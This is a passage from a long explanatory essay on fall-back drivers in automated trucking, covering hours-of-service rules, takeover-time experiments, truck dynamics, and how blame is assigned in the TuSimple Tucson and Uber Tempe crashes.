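
This is a forecast based on interviews and history, and nobody has hauled enough freight with autopilot to test it. Six years later, Kodiak and Torc are trying to remove the driver altogether, which looks more like the exit-to-exit model. Viscelli could still be right, because he said autopilot would be profitable only under certain rules.

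His account also supports the case for the fall-back role, because it shows how bad the conventional job can be. Truckload drivers spend weeks or months away and sleep in their trucks, and many work 90 or more hours a week, much of it unpaid. A fall-back job with shorter hours and an hourly wage could well be an improvement.

### Does time in the seat count as work or rest?

Whether companies can afford autopilot depends largely on how regulators count the hours when the truck drives itself. Federal hours-of-service rules allow a freight driver to drive for at most 11 hours, within a 14-hour window, after 10 hours off duty. They also limit her to 60 hours on duty in seven days, or 70 in eight.

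At 60 mph, a driver can cover at most 660 miles in 11 hours. If time in the seat counts as driving, automation doesn't raise that limit, and Viscelli thinks this would probably make autopilot prohibitively expensive. If time in the bunk counts as rest while the truck drives itself, the truck could keep moving for most of the day with one person on board, and the company would gain a great deal.

FMCSA's 2019 position was that the limits still apply. The BUILD America 250 Act, described in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026), would write a version of this into law. Any time a person spends monitoring an automated truck would count as driving time, and a Level 3 truck would need a fall-back driver in the driver's seat. Despite that paper's title, only a House committee had approved the bill, by 62 votes to 2 in May 2026.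 The full House had not voted by early November, and Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, thought a vote unlikely before the new Congress.

Even if Congress revived the bill, its monitoring clause wouldn't settle how to count the hours of a driver asleep in the bunk of a Level 4 truck. She isn't monitoring anything, so the clause doesn't make her time count as driving, but it doesn't make it count as rest either. The bill would have a committee recommend changes to the hours rules for fall-back drivers. FMCSA is also drafting its own rules for automated trucks, and *What DOT's AV Strategy Means for Trucking* (Lockridge, 2026) lists hours of service among the questions those rules raise.

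Sleeping on the move is also hard to schedule. Viscelli puts the average truckload trip at 400 to 500 miles, which takes about seven to eight hours at 60 mph, so a driver who slept the whole way would still fall short of ten hours off. The Trucker's *Rethinking the clock* explains that the rules already let drivers split their rest if one part includes at least seven hours in the sleeper berth. FMCSA plans to test splits as even as five hours and five. Such splits would make sleeping on the move easier to schedule, but nobody yet knows how well people sleep in a truck that is driving itself. Viscelli notes that the teams who take turns in the bunk today are often couples or relatives, because sleeping while someone else drives takes a lot of trust.

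Pay is a separate question. In 2018 a federal court in Arkansas ruled that long-haul drivers were entitled to the minimum wage for at least 16 hours a day. In 2019 the Trump administration issued guidance that presumes drivers need not be paid for time in the sleeper berth when they are free of all duties. A driver who must answer an alarm is arguably not free of all duties, even if she is lying down. Her time on call would go unpaid if regulators counted it as rest and her employer treated it the same way.

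### The US study of human and automation teams

Regulators have little evidence on these questions, so FMCSA has commissioned a study from the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute. FMCSA's *Safety Impacts of Human-Automated Driving System (ADS) Team Driving Applications* describes a plan for about 80 licensed commercial drivers to each spend a 17-hour session in a heavy-truck simulator with Level 4 automation. Each driver will be paid up to $975.

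The researchers will assign each driver at random to one of four arrangements:

- a driver in the cab of an automated truck
- a driver whose truck leads an automated truck that follows it
- a driver in the cab who works with a remote assistant
- a remote driver who works with an automated truck

Control passes between the driver and the automation every few hours, for 16 hours in total. Before and after each driving spell, the driver takes a three-minute reaction test that measures alertness. Cameras and eye trackers record drowsiness, distraction and where the driver looks. The researchers want to know, among other things, whether automation changes how tired drivers get, how fatigue affects their return to driving, and when, if ever, a driver can safely leave the seat.

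No results appear to be public. FMCSA's privacy assessment *Safety Impacts of Human-Automated Driving Systems Team Driving Applications (ADS-Teams)* (November 2025) still describes the sessions in the future tense.

The design suits the hours-of-service question well because, unlike the Volvo experiments, it uses professional drivers and lasts a whole working day. It will reveal less about the fall-back role, because the handovers are all scheduled, and a driver who copes with those may still cope badly with an unexpected one. The 80 drivers are also split between four arrangements, leaving only about 20 in each group, and one day can't show how a year in the job affects someone.

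A second, more relevant FMCSA study will test about 100 truck drivers in a simulator at Levels 2 and 3, according to a notice in the Federal Register. It will examine how they transfer control, what happens when they do other tasks, and whether training helps. According to Transport Topics' *FMCSA Plans Driver Behavior Study on Self-Driving Trucks*, the agency considers this middle range of automation "ripe for overreliance".

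### What test drivers report

The University of California white paper *Autonomous Trucking* is more hopeful than Viscelli about the future of the work. It predicts that people will have lasting roles in designing, testing, supervising and maintaining the trucks, some on board and others remotely, whether the industry adopts driverless trucks, platoons or driver assistance. The paper recommends investing in retraining, and the BUILD America 250 Act would have provided about $27.5 million to $30 million a year for it, according to FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework*.

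The white paper acknowledges that a job can last without being a good one. Like Viscelli, it predicts that regulation will shape the quality of these jobs. The two differ mostly in emphasis. Viscelli warns what companies will do if policy doesn't change, while the white paper describes what better policy could achieve.

Drivers who already supervise automated trucks give some support to the hopeful view. FreightWaves' *More than babysitters*, apparently from about 2021, profiles two of them. Beverly Morrison hauled gasoline for 25 years before joining the developer Embark. Ruben Cardenas joined Plus after 22 years of driving, partly because he was tired of breakdowns and wanted more time at home with a baby on the way.

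Cardenas and Morrison both describe active jobs. Cardenas usually has an engineer beside him when they are tuning the system, and he judges whether a test is safe for public roads or needs a closed course. Morrison learned how the system worked from Embark's engineers, and during the pandemic she labelled traffic cones and warning signs in the data used to train the truck to recognize lane closures. On the illustrative scale above, jobs like these might match the conventional driver's total of 18.

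Test drivers find monitoring tiring. Cardenas said they need breaks more often than ordinary drivers "because we're under such concentration", and that they usually take more than the rules require. This fits Warm and colleagues' view of monitoring, and it gives regulators a reason to count monitoring as driving time.

These accounts come from two people who believed in the technology and whose employers had an interest in good publicity. Someone who had quit out of boredom might describe the job differently. Such jobs were also rare. FreightWaves guessed that the industry employed no more than about a hundred of these drivers, while Viscelli counts roughly 200,000 drivers in the long-distance truckload work most likely to be automated.

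The working conditions would be hard to reproduce in routine freight. Plus kept Cardenas's schedule safely within the legal limits and got him home regularly. The developer TuSimple swapped drivers during a 14-hour watermelon delivery from Arizona to Oklahoma City, which included 900 miles under automation. A development company can pay for that because the trip also produces test data. A haulage company sells only the delivery, so it would want one driver on board for as many hours as the law allows, with no engineer to talk to.

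The appeal of the test driver's job also depends on the truck being unfinished. While engineers are still working on the truck, the driver has faults to report and soon sees them fixed. As the truck improves, she has less to do, and she may not enjoy sitting in it once it works, even if she enjoyed helping to build it.

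## How long a takeover takes in a heavy truck

Researchers have timed thousands of takeovers, mostly in cars and car simulators, and their results vary widely. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, cites a 2019 meta-analysis of 520 cases in which average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. The results differ partly because people and situations differ, and partly because researchers stop timing at different points.

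### The stages of a takeover

Suppose the driver on the Laredo run is reading on a tablet when the chime sounds. She has to notice it, look up and put her hands on the wheel. Then she has to understand the scene, which might include a police officer, a row of cones and a van alongside her trailer. She has to choose between slowing down and changing lanes, act, and steady the truck afterwards. These stages overlap, and people don't always go through them in this order.

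Takeover time covers only some of the stages, from the takeover request to the start of manual driving. Researchers define that start in different ways. Some use the moment the driver touches the wheel or presses a button. Liang and colleagues prefer the first conscious input, which researchers usually identify by a steering-wheel angle of more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed by more than 10%. If a driver grabs the wheel after one second and stares at the cones for three more before steering, her takeover time is one second by the first definition and four by the second.

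The time budget is how long the situation gives the driver to take over, regardless of how long she actually takes. Takeover quality is how well she drives once she has control. Researchers judge it by indicators such as how much the vehicle wanders in its lane, how hard the driver brakes and how close she comes to a collision. Liang and colleagues count 38 such indicators and find no accepted standard. A single indicator can also mislead. For example, a driver who brakes violently may score well on distance to the car in front but risk being hit by a vehicle close behind.

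### What the truck does in the meantime

A European truck at a typical motorway speed of 90 km/h covers 25 metres a second. If the automation holds that speed during the takeover, the truck travels about 20 metres in 0.81 seconds, 60 metres in 2.4 seconds, 128 metres in 5.1 seconds and 250 metres in 10 seconds.

The driver may then have to stop. The US federal brake standard requires a typical new tractor, loaded to its full rated weight, to stop from 60 mph within 250 feet (76 metres). Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the same truck would need about 66 metres from 90 km/h, and more on a wet road or with worn brakes.

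Suppose a truck at 90 km/h issues a takeover request 150 metres before a stationary car, and the driver can't change lanes. At that speed the truck would reach the car in six seconds, which many researchers would call a six-second time budget. But the driver needs the last 66 metres for braking, so she has only 84 metres, or about 3.4 seconds, to take control. If she brakes fully after 2.4 seconds, she stops 24 metres short of the car. If she takes 5.1 seconds, she hits it at over 70 km/h, even though she responded within the six seconds.

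The driver has even less time when the truck drifts out of its lane. A truck 2.55 metres wide, centred in a lane 3.75 metres wide, has 60 centimetres to spare on each side. If it drifts off at an angle of one degree while travelling at 25 metres a second, it moves sideways at 25 × sin 1°, or about 0.44 metres a second, and reaches the line in about 1.4 seconds. After 5.1 seconds it has moved more than two metres sideways.

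A driver who takes over late is likely to steer abruptly, which is much more dangerous in a loaded truck than in a car. In a bend or a swerve, a rigid vehicle tips outwards when its sideways acceleration, measured in units of gravity (g), reaches half the distance between its left and right wheels divided by the height of its centre of gravity. A truck with wheels 2 metres apart and a centre of gravity 2 metres up tips at 1 ÷ 2, or 0.5 g. A car with wheels 1.5 metres apart and a centre of gravity 0.55 metres up would tip at about 1.4 g, but its tyres would normally slide first. These dimensions are illustrative, and a real truck tips at a somewhat lower acceleration than the formula gives because its springs and tyres let the load lean outwards.

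A tractor-trailer can also jackknife because it has a hinge in the middle. Tyres have a limited amount of grip, which braking and steering share. If the driver brakes and steers hard at the same time, the tractor's rear wheels can slide while the trailer is still pushing from behind. The trailer then swings the tractor round until the two fold together. Anti-lock brakes make this less likely, but they can't increase the grip available.

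### Professional drivers on a test track

Researchers timed takeovers in a real truck in a study published in 2020. They recruited 27 professional drivers through haulage and logistics firms. The drivers took a Mercedes-Benz Actros with a prototype Level 3 system around a high-speed oval at Papenburg in Germany. After technical problems and one driver's discomfort, 20 drivers remained for the analysis. All were men, averaged 47 years old and drove about 64,000 kilometres a year.

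The automation worked only on the straights, and the drivers drove the steep curves themselves. On the straights they could play a geography quiz on a mounted tablet, or ignore it. They met three kinds of takeover:

- A yellow warning appeared near the end of a straight, with a ten-second countdown. The drivers knew it was coming and why.
- A red warning could appear anywhere on a straight and told the driver to take control immediately, although the truck kept driving normally.
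- In a "lane twitch", the red warning came with a jerk of the steering wheel of about 19 degrees to the right, which moved the truck an average of 21 centimetres sideways.

Drivers responded quickly in the main part of the experiment. Those whose hands were off the wheel took an average of 0.36 seconds to look at the road, 0.73 seconds to touch the wheel and 1.09 seconds to make a first reaction. Drivers took an average of 0.81 seconds to first react to their first lane twitch in this part and 0.73 seconds for later twitches, but the difference was not significant. Being busy with the quiz just before the warning made no significant difference either. The researchers put the upper end of the range for first reactions at just under 2.4 seconds.

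The same team had earlier recorded 755 urgent takeovers in a truck simulator, with a mean first reaction time of 1.35 seconds and almost all reactions under 2.82 seconds. Reactions in the real truck on the track were slightly faster but similar. This is evidence against the common complaint that people in simulators respond with less urgency because they are in no danger.

However, the researchers counted very small movements as reactions. They stopped the clock when a driver moved a pedal by more than 5% or applied a turning force of one newton metre to the wheel, which is a light tug. They acknowledge that drivers may have responded by instinct when they felt the truck lurch. For safety reasons there was no obstacle, so the drivers didn't have to understand a hazard or choose a manoeuvre. The researchers also couldn't measure how well the drivers steered afterwards, because they couldn't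 locate the truck precisely enough. The experiment therefore provides good evidence about the early stages of a takeover but almost none about the later ones.

The upper limit of 2.4 seconds may be too low. The researchers calculated it by adding three standard deviations to the mean, which works for a symmetrical bell curve, but takeover times usually have a long tail of slow responses, as Liang and colleagues point out. If these times followed a lognormal curve, which is common for such data, the equivalent limit would be about 3.1 seconds, or 77 metres of road. The researchers regarded their times as the minimum that an automated truck must allow for, and expected slower reactions after long automated drives.

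### Truck drivers who are reading or resting

*Taking Back the Wheel* (Zhang, 2021) reports an experiment on how long drivers take to resume control when nobody hurries them. In a moving simulator, 22 truck drivers each sat in the second truck of an automated pair, which drove itself at 80 km/h and needed no supervision. When a message and a sound signalled them to take over, they pressed a button on the wheel once they felt ready.

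The drivers took 4.45 seconds on average to press the button, with a range of 1.75 to 11.31 seconds, and 95% pressed it within 8.5 seconds. Those who had been watching the road were about three seconds faster than those who had been using a hand-held tablet or resting with their eyes closed.

Zhang split each takeover time into the part before the driver's hands began to move and the part after. For drivers with a tablet, almost all the delay came after their hands began to move. They needed 4.61 seconds to put the tablet away and press the button, compared with 1.67 seconds for those who had been watching the road. Two drivers also had to put their glasses on or take them off. Six of those who had been resting had leaned back and needed to adjust the seat first, which brought their average movement time to 5.68 seconds.

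These delays are fairly easy to reduce. In a second experiment, the tablet was on a mount, and drivers took back control 2.8 seconds sooner than those who had held it. Zhang concluded that drivers shouldn't use hand-held devices if an urgent takeover is possible. The mount could also help explain why the quiz made so little difference at Papenburg, where the tablet was mounted too.

Drivers needed time to settle back into driving after pressing the button. In the first experiment, they wandered more in their lane for the first 10 seconds and took up to 20 seconds to steady their speed, during which a truck at 80 km/h covers about 440 metres. They also kept increasing their distance from the truck in front for about a minute and a half, because the automation had followed it much more closely than they liked.

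Still, most of them could handle a simple emergency. In some trials the truck in front braked hard three seconds after the driver took control. All 22 drivers braked in time, after about one second on average, whether they had been watching the road or using the tablet. In a separate trial the automation failed unexpectedly and the drivers suddenly found a stationary truck ahead. They all avoided it, but they had been watching the road beforehand as test drivers should, which Level 3 automation does not require.

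Drivers who rested with their eyes closed were less reliable. In the second experiment, one of them ran into the braking truck. Across both experiments, every takeover longer than about 8.6 seconds came from a driver who had closed his eyes and seemed to have fallen asleep. One appeared confused for several seconds after waking. In the first experiment, these drivers had rested for only about eight minutes. Someone who has slept for two hours may well take longer, and their first action may be poor.

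### Early, late and missing warnings

The best evidence in favour of the fall-back role comes from cars. *It's about time!* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza, 2022) reused the scenario in which 28% of Victor and colleagues' supervising drivers had hit an obstacle. The study tested 48 Volvo employees, none of them test drivers, on a test track near Gothenburg. For 33 of them, a hidden driver in the back seat simulated a Level 3 system, and they could read or use their phones. The other 15 steered themselves and used adaptive cruise control to keep their distance from the car in front.

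As before, the car in front swerved after 30 minutes, and this time it always revealed a balloon car. Of the drivers with automation, 17 had received a takeover request 9 seconds before they would reach the balloon car, and 16 had received it 18 seconds before. Nobody crashed in any group.

The likely reason is that the request came well before the hazard. Drivers had to hold down two buttons to switch off the automation, and a voice then told them to drive the car. By the time the obstacle appeared, all 33 had their hands on the wheel and knew they were driving. All but one said they had understood that they had to act, whereas the drivers who crashed in Victor and colleagues' experiment had expected the car to deal with the obstacle.

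The additional nine seconds also improved the response. Drivers with the early request began to steer 3.2 seconds before they would have reached the obstacle, compared with 2.5 seconds for those with the late request and 2.8 seconds for those using cruise control. Pipkorn and colleagues found that the extra time lengthened takeover time by only about 0.6 seconds, whereas earlier research implied an increase of about 2.4 seconds.

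For a truck, how hard the drivers swerved may matter more than the absence of crashes. In cars travelling at about 70 km/h, peak sideways acceleration averaged about 2.5 m/s² in the late group and 1.5 m/s² in the early group. Following the same path at 90 km/h requires (90 ÷ 70)², or about 1.65 times, as much sideways acceleration, which is roughly 0.42 g for the late swerve and 0.26 g for the early one. The illustrative truck tips over at 0.5 g, so the late swerve comes uncomfortably close, while the early one leaves a reasonable margin. The comparison is rough, because a truck driver would probably steer differently, but it suggests that a time budget that is adequate in a car may be too short in a loaded truck.

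None of the 33 drivers crashed, but the true crash rate could still be as high as 9% (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). Three drivers in the early group took ten seconds or more to switch off the automation. One had her feet up on the seat and was using both a phone and a notebook, and the other two did not press the buttons properly on the first try. Pipkorn and colleagues thought these three would probably have reacted too late, or even crashed, if they had received the late request.

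DEKRA's *Great Need for Research into Human Takeover from Automated Driving* (2024) describes a less reassuring test, which DEKRA ran with the Technical University of Dresden. For 40 minutes, 49 ordinary drivers with no experience of automated driving rode around a track in a car that seemed to drive itself. They read, answered emails or did something else of their choice while a safety driver secretly steered with a joystick. Some then received a takeover request explained by a sensor malfunction, and others received one for no apparent reason. Later, the car drifted slowly into the oncoming lane without warning.

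After a clear request, drivers took 5.1 seconds on average to put their hands on the wheel. But in the silent failure, none took control both safely and in time. Six regained control when the car was already partly in the oncoming lane, and 40 reacted too late or not at all. Most did not notice the drift or did not recognize it as dangerous.

DEKRA's traffic psychologists interpret the 5.1 seconds as time drivers spent rebuilding their situation awareness, their grasp of what was around the car and what would happen next. Zhang's results suggest another explanation, that people holding a book or a phone need time to put it down. Both probably contribute. The difference matters to designers because a tablet mount would spare drivers from putting a device down but do little to help them rebuild situation awareness.

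| Experiment | Drivers | Automated driving before the request | Action timed | Average time | Distance at 90 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papenburg track | 20 truck drivers | Under 3 minutes | First light input to wheel or pedal | 1.09 s | 27 m |
| Zhang, first experiment, all conditions | 22 truck drivers | 4 or 8 minutes | Pressing a button, with no time limit | 4.45 s | 111 m |
| Pipkorn and colleagues | 33 car drivers | About 30 minutes | Hands on wheel | 2.7 s | 68 m |
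| DEKRA | 49 car drivers | Part of a 40-minute drive | Hands on wheel | 5.1 s | 128 m |

### Are truck drivers fast enough?

The fastest times in the table are those of truck drivers, and the median times of Zhang's drivers were between 0.7 and 1.7 seconds shorter than those of car drivers in a comparable study. A defender of the role can point out that truck drivers are professionals, but Zhang offered several explanations unrelated to skill. For instance, her drivers only had to press a button, while the car drivers had to brake or steer. Her drivers had also met the same situation repeatedly.

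Whether truck drivers can take over fast enough depends mostly on what has gone wrong. When the end of the route is known 1.5 kilometres ahead, the truck can give a minute's notice, which should be enough for nearly any driver who is awake. In the simulator study *Takeover Requests in Highly Automated Truck Driving*, Richardson, Flohr and Michel (2018) gave thirty truck drivers a 60-second warning for roadworks and the end of the motorway, but only 10 seconds for missing lane markings or a sensor fault. They asked for the drivers' opinions and did not report reaction times. The drivers rated a display that showed how many seconds remained as more useful than one that only asked them to take over.

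Ten seconds is probably enough for most alert drivers, but a fleet also has to plan for the slower ones. If 1% of drivers need longer, and each of 1,000 trucks issues one urgent takeover request a month, drivers would respond too late to about 120 of the 12,000 requests each year. An experiment with 20 or 30 drivers would usually include none of these slower drivers.

Liang and colleagues argue that the system should estimate how long a particular driver will need to take over and add a buffer. In the studies they compared, researchers recommended budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. The buffer averaged about 6 seconds on top of a takeover time of 2.65 seconds, for a total of about 8.7 seconds, in which a truck at 90 km/h travels 216 metres. Liang and colleagues also warn that drivers may take very early requests for false alarms, though nobody has yet measured the curve they propose to relate time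 budgets to outcomes.

A truck can give a sleepy or distracted driver more time only if it detects the problem early enough. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that vehicles could warn each other of hazards out of sight, which would help with a crash around a bend but not when the truck's own steering or sensors fail. The truck must then be able to keep itself safe for several seconds, however quick the driver is.

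In a sudden lane departure, even reactions as quick as those at Papenburg leave little room. A truck drifting at one degree moves 35 centimetres sideways in the 0.81 seconds before the driver begins to correct it, more than half of the 60 centimetres it has to spare. The Papenburg drivers also had an alarm and a jerk of the wheel to alert them. A quiet drift comes with neither, and judging by DEKRA's test, a driver who is reading would probably react too late.

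### Does a fast hand mean the driver understands?

Drivers often reach for the wheel before they look at the road. In the Gothenburg experiment, drivers put their hands on the wheel after an average of 2.7 seconds, but first looked at the road after 2.9 seconds in the early group and 3.4 seconds in the late group. Six of the 33 switched off the automation before looking back at the road. Many looked first at the instrument display, which had just made a noise. Pipkorn and colleagues warn that a takeover request can draw a driver's eyes away from the road at a bad moment.

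A single glance at the road isn't enough either. The late group began to keep their eyes steadily on the road ahead 5.7 seconds after the request, and the early group after 9.3 seconds. The early group took longer because they had more time to put things away and check that the automation was off, not because they were less careful. Much can still remain undone after a takeover has been recorded as successful.

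The scene also affects how long the later stages take. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) had people in a car simulator respond to either a pedestrian or a crash scene ahead while doing nothing else, holding a conversation or working on a memory task. The type of hazard affected their driving more than the extra task did. Moving pedestrians led to longer and more variable manoeuvres than the stationary crash scene. If this also holds for trucks, experiments without a hazard omit the most variable part of the takeover.

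Truck drivers face choices that no car experiment includes. A driver who swerves around a stationary car must remember the length of her trailer, judge the gap in the next lane and avoid steering back too sharply. Richardson and colleagues considered truck driving too different from car driving for results to transfer between them. This is too strong for the simplest stages of a takeover, since there is little reason to think a truck driver's eyes move differently, but it is more persuasive for choosing a manoeuvre and steadying the truck.

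### One failure after months without any

The Papenburg drivers had already done seven takeovers, some of them announced in advance, before the main part of the experiment began. Each driver did about 18 in a session of around 45 minutes. Someone who drives 2,000 hours a year and meets one critical failure every 10,000 hours would take 90 years to experience that many. The automated stretches were also short. A truck at 90 km/h covers a four-kilometre straight in 2 minutes 40 seconds, which leaves the driver hardly any time to become bored.

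Frequent requests probably keep drivers alert. DEKRA found that after a single takeover request, people spent about 44% of their time watching the traffic and the car's controls, up from 35%. That share rose to 54% after the silent failure. A driver who has just had three requests in five minutes is therefore likely to be watching far more closely than one whose last request was months ago. The first-failure effect would widen the gap.

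Some evidence, however, suggests that drivers need little practice to grab the wheel when a truck lurches. The Papenburg drivers reacted to the first lane twitch, which was new to them, about as fast as they did to later ones. But they had practised responding to the red warning that came with it, and they knew they were in a prototype that might signal them to take over at any moment.

Researchers repeat takeovers with the same drivers because surprising each driver only once would require a new driver for every measurement, each paid to sit through hours of uneventful driving first. FMCSA's planned day-long sessions will not show how drivers respond to a surprise failure, because the handovers are scheduled. A better test of the fall-back role would give each of several hundred truck drivers one unannounced failure late in a long shift, with a real choice to make, and would record whether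 the truck stayed upright and in a safe place. Even that test would leave out the months of trouble-free driving that come before a real failure, which only records from trucks in service could cover.

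## Whether the driver can fairly be blamed

People who ask whether a driver was at fault for a crash may be asking whether she caused it, had a duty to prevent it, could have prevented it, or deserves blame for it.

Suppose the truck on the Laredo run misreads the lane closure, gives no warning and hits a parked police car. The automation was steering, so the driver did not cause the crash the way someone who swerves into a car does. If she is a test driver, she had a duty to watch the road and step in. Whether she could have done so depends on how early the cones came into view and how alert anyone would be after three hours. If she had the duty and the ability but didn't bother, she deserves blame. A Level 3 driver would have had no duty to watch, so it would be odd to blame her for missing the cones.

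*How to ensure control of cooperative vehicle and truck platoons* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2021) separates active responsibility, the duty to control a vehicle, from passive responsibility, which is being open to blame when something goes wrong. An employer can give a driver the duty by writing it into a manual, but that doesn't automatically make the driver open to blame, because the manual may require something nobody can do.

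### The argument that blame is often misplaced

1. A person deserves blame for failing to prevent a crash only if she had a fair chance to prevent it.
2. The fall-back role often denies the driver that chance.
3. So people who blame fall-back drivers for crashes are often wrong.

Few people would reject the first premise, but they may disagree about what counts as a fair chance. Avoiding the crash must be physically possible, and the driver must also be able to tell that she needs to act and to do so without exceptional talent. One rough test is to imagine a hundred other trained and willing drivers in her seat. She had a fair chance if nearly all of them would have avoided the crash, but if half would have crashed too, we can conclude very little about her from the fact that she did.

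Volvo's test-track results are an awkward case in between. Most of the supervising drivers avoided the obstacle, so the task was possible. But more than a quarter of them failed even though they were willing, so failure here is poor evidence of carelessness.

The second premise is true of only some failures. According to the evidence on takeover times, most alert drivers can handle a takeover request that comes ten seconds ahead, but most drivers who are reading can't handle a failure that comes without warning. The argument therefore doesn't show that fall-back drivers as a group are blameless. Anyone assigning blame has to find out what the particular driver could have done, and when.

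### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) offers an explanation for why people would blame a driver who had no fair chance to prevent the accident. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control takes the blame for an accident, which protects the reputation of the technology and its builders.

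One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no gauge that directly measured the water level in a key tank, and the indirect reading they relied on was wrong, so they concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The press blamed human error. The operators made the accident worse, but they acted on false information from a control room that other people had designed.

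Elish distinguishes this from ordinary scapegoating because the structure of the system can shift blame to the operator without anyone intending it. Her example is the aircraft autopilot, which counts as working correctly under US certification standards if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the certified equipment has not malfunctioned, so the blame falls on the pilot. The same reasoning would apply to a Level 3 truck. If its specification requires ten seconds' notice and it gives that much, any crash that follows looks like the driver's failure, even if ten seconds was too short for that situation.

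Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses. The technicians could not see that it had malfunctioned, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer's software. Elish infers that moral crumple zones tend to form soon after a highly publicized accident, before investigators have finished.

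Her concept explains how the wrong person can be blamed, but it can't show whether that happened in a given case. An operator can be a convenient person to blame and still deserve it. To decide whether the operator deserves blame, we need an independent account of who had control.

### Tracking and tracing

The best-developed account is meaningful human control, which began in the debate about autonomous weapons. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed it into a philosophical account with two conditions.

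Tracking requires the whole system, including machines and people, to respond to the relevant human reasons. These range from a driver's intention to change lanes to society's interest in keeping trucks from hitting pedestrians. A truck can meet this condition with nobody steering, as long as its behavior fits those reasons.

Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system, not necessarily the driver, understands what the system can do and recognizes that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does. Calvert and colleagues interpret tracing as also requiring that this person have the skill and capacity to exercise control.

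If a truck hands over control half a second before a collision, either the automation or the driver has operational control at every moment. But the driver can't do anything useful in that half second, so her control isn't meaningful.

Calvert and Zgonnikov (2025), in *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles*, apply both conditions to Levels 2 and 3, drawing on a workshop with 11 experts from universities, industry and government. The participants agreed that drivers' control at these levels is often not meaningful. Drivers misunderstand their role, overestimate the system and sometimes don't know which mode the vehicle is in, all of which are failures of tracing. Participants also criticized systems that have no adequate backup when the human fails to respond, which is a failure of tracking. They warned that naming someone as liable does not settle who is really responsible.

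These are the considered opinions of 11 people, most of whom probably thought mainly of cars. The paper also assumes that a Level 3 driver must stay vigilant at all times. SAE's definition doesn't require this, so the paper's criticism fits Level 2 drivers and test drivers better.

### TuSimple near Tucson, 2022

On 6 April 2022 a truck fitted with TuSimple's automation was travelling on Interstate 10 in Tucson, Arizona, with a safety driver and a test engineer on board. When they switched the automation on, the truck veered left across the highway and hit a concrete barrier. Nobody was hurt.

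TuSimple blamed its crew, telling the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, that the driver and engineer had tried to engage the system although its computer had not been initialized. Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Looks into TuSimple Accident* (2022) quotes the company's summary, "a failed attempt to engage the system as a result of human error". By TuSimple's account, the driver then took over the steering and limited the damage to a scuffed tyre and a broken radar unit.

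According to an internal company report described in The Wall Street Journal's *Self-Driving Truck Accident Draws Attention to Safety at TuSimple* (2022), the truck had carried out a left-turn command that was two and a half minutes old and that the system should have erased. At 65 mph a truck covers about 2.7 miles in that time, so the command was meant for a stretch of road far behind it.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University told the Journal that it was misleading to blame the whole accident on human error, because the automation had turned the wheel. They listed three ordinary safeguards, any of which would probably have prevented the crash:

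- The system should not let anyone engage it while it isn't working properly.
- The truck should ignore commands that are even a couple of hundredths of a second old. This one was several thousand times older.
- The truck should never turn that sharply at 65 mph.

The crew's mistake and the missing safeguards were both necessary for the crash, but the missing safeguards are the stronger ground for blame. Engineers know that people skip steps in a procedure, which is why a car with an automatic gearbox won't start in drive. After the crash, TuSimple changed its software so that nobody could engage the system unless it was fully functional. The change was sensible, but it also shows that the company could have prevented this kind of error earlier. A former TuSimple engineer told The Wall Street Journal that the change was long overdue.

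How much blame the crew deserve depends on what they could see. If a screen showed that the computer wasn't ready and they went ahead anyway, they were careless. If nothing in the cab showed whether the system was ready, they made a mistake that almost anyone would eventually make. The driver seems to have done well as a fall-back, catching a sudden failure at highway speed, but the company still publicly summarized the incident as "human error".

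Elish's concept fits that summary closely. In its account, the company treats the technology as sound and the people nearest to it as faulty. But the blame did not stay on those people for long, because outside engineers challenged the account within months and the press reported their objections.

FMCSA opened a safety compliance investigation into TuSimple in May 2022, and NHTSA joined it. The Truckers Report relays TuSimple's statement that FMCSA had cleared the company and that nobody imposed penalties. Even if that is accurate, a decision not to penalize the company is not a finding that the crew were to blame.

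Some of TuSimple's safety drivers had earlier complained that turning the steering wheel didn't always switch off the automation, according to unnamed people who spoke to the Journal. The same people said managers dismissed the complaint, while the company said it actively sought and reviewed employees' concerns. If the complaint was accurate, those drivers had a duty to take over but couldn't always do so by turning the wheel.

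### Uber in Tempe, 2018

The best-documented case involves a car. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle, a Volvo SUV with Uber's own automation, killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. One paid operator sat behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash.

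| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected the pedestrian, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The software reclassified her as an unknown object and predicted that she would stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The software classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It saw an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around it |
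| 1.2 | It predicted a collision and held back from braking for one second, with no alert to the operator |
| About 1 | The operator looked back at the road |
| 0.2 | An alert sounded, and the software began a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator began to steer |

Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it kept losing the evidence that she was crossing the road. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk only if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian, which it never did. This tracking failure came from the design. People often cross roads in the middle of a block, and Uber had built a system that responded poorly when they did.

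Uber added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard, or the operator time to take over, but the software gave her no signal that it was waiting. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking while Uber's automation was on, without fully replacing them.

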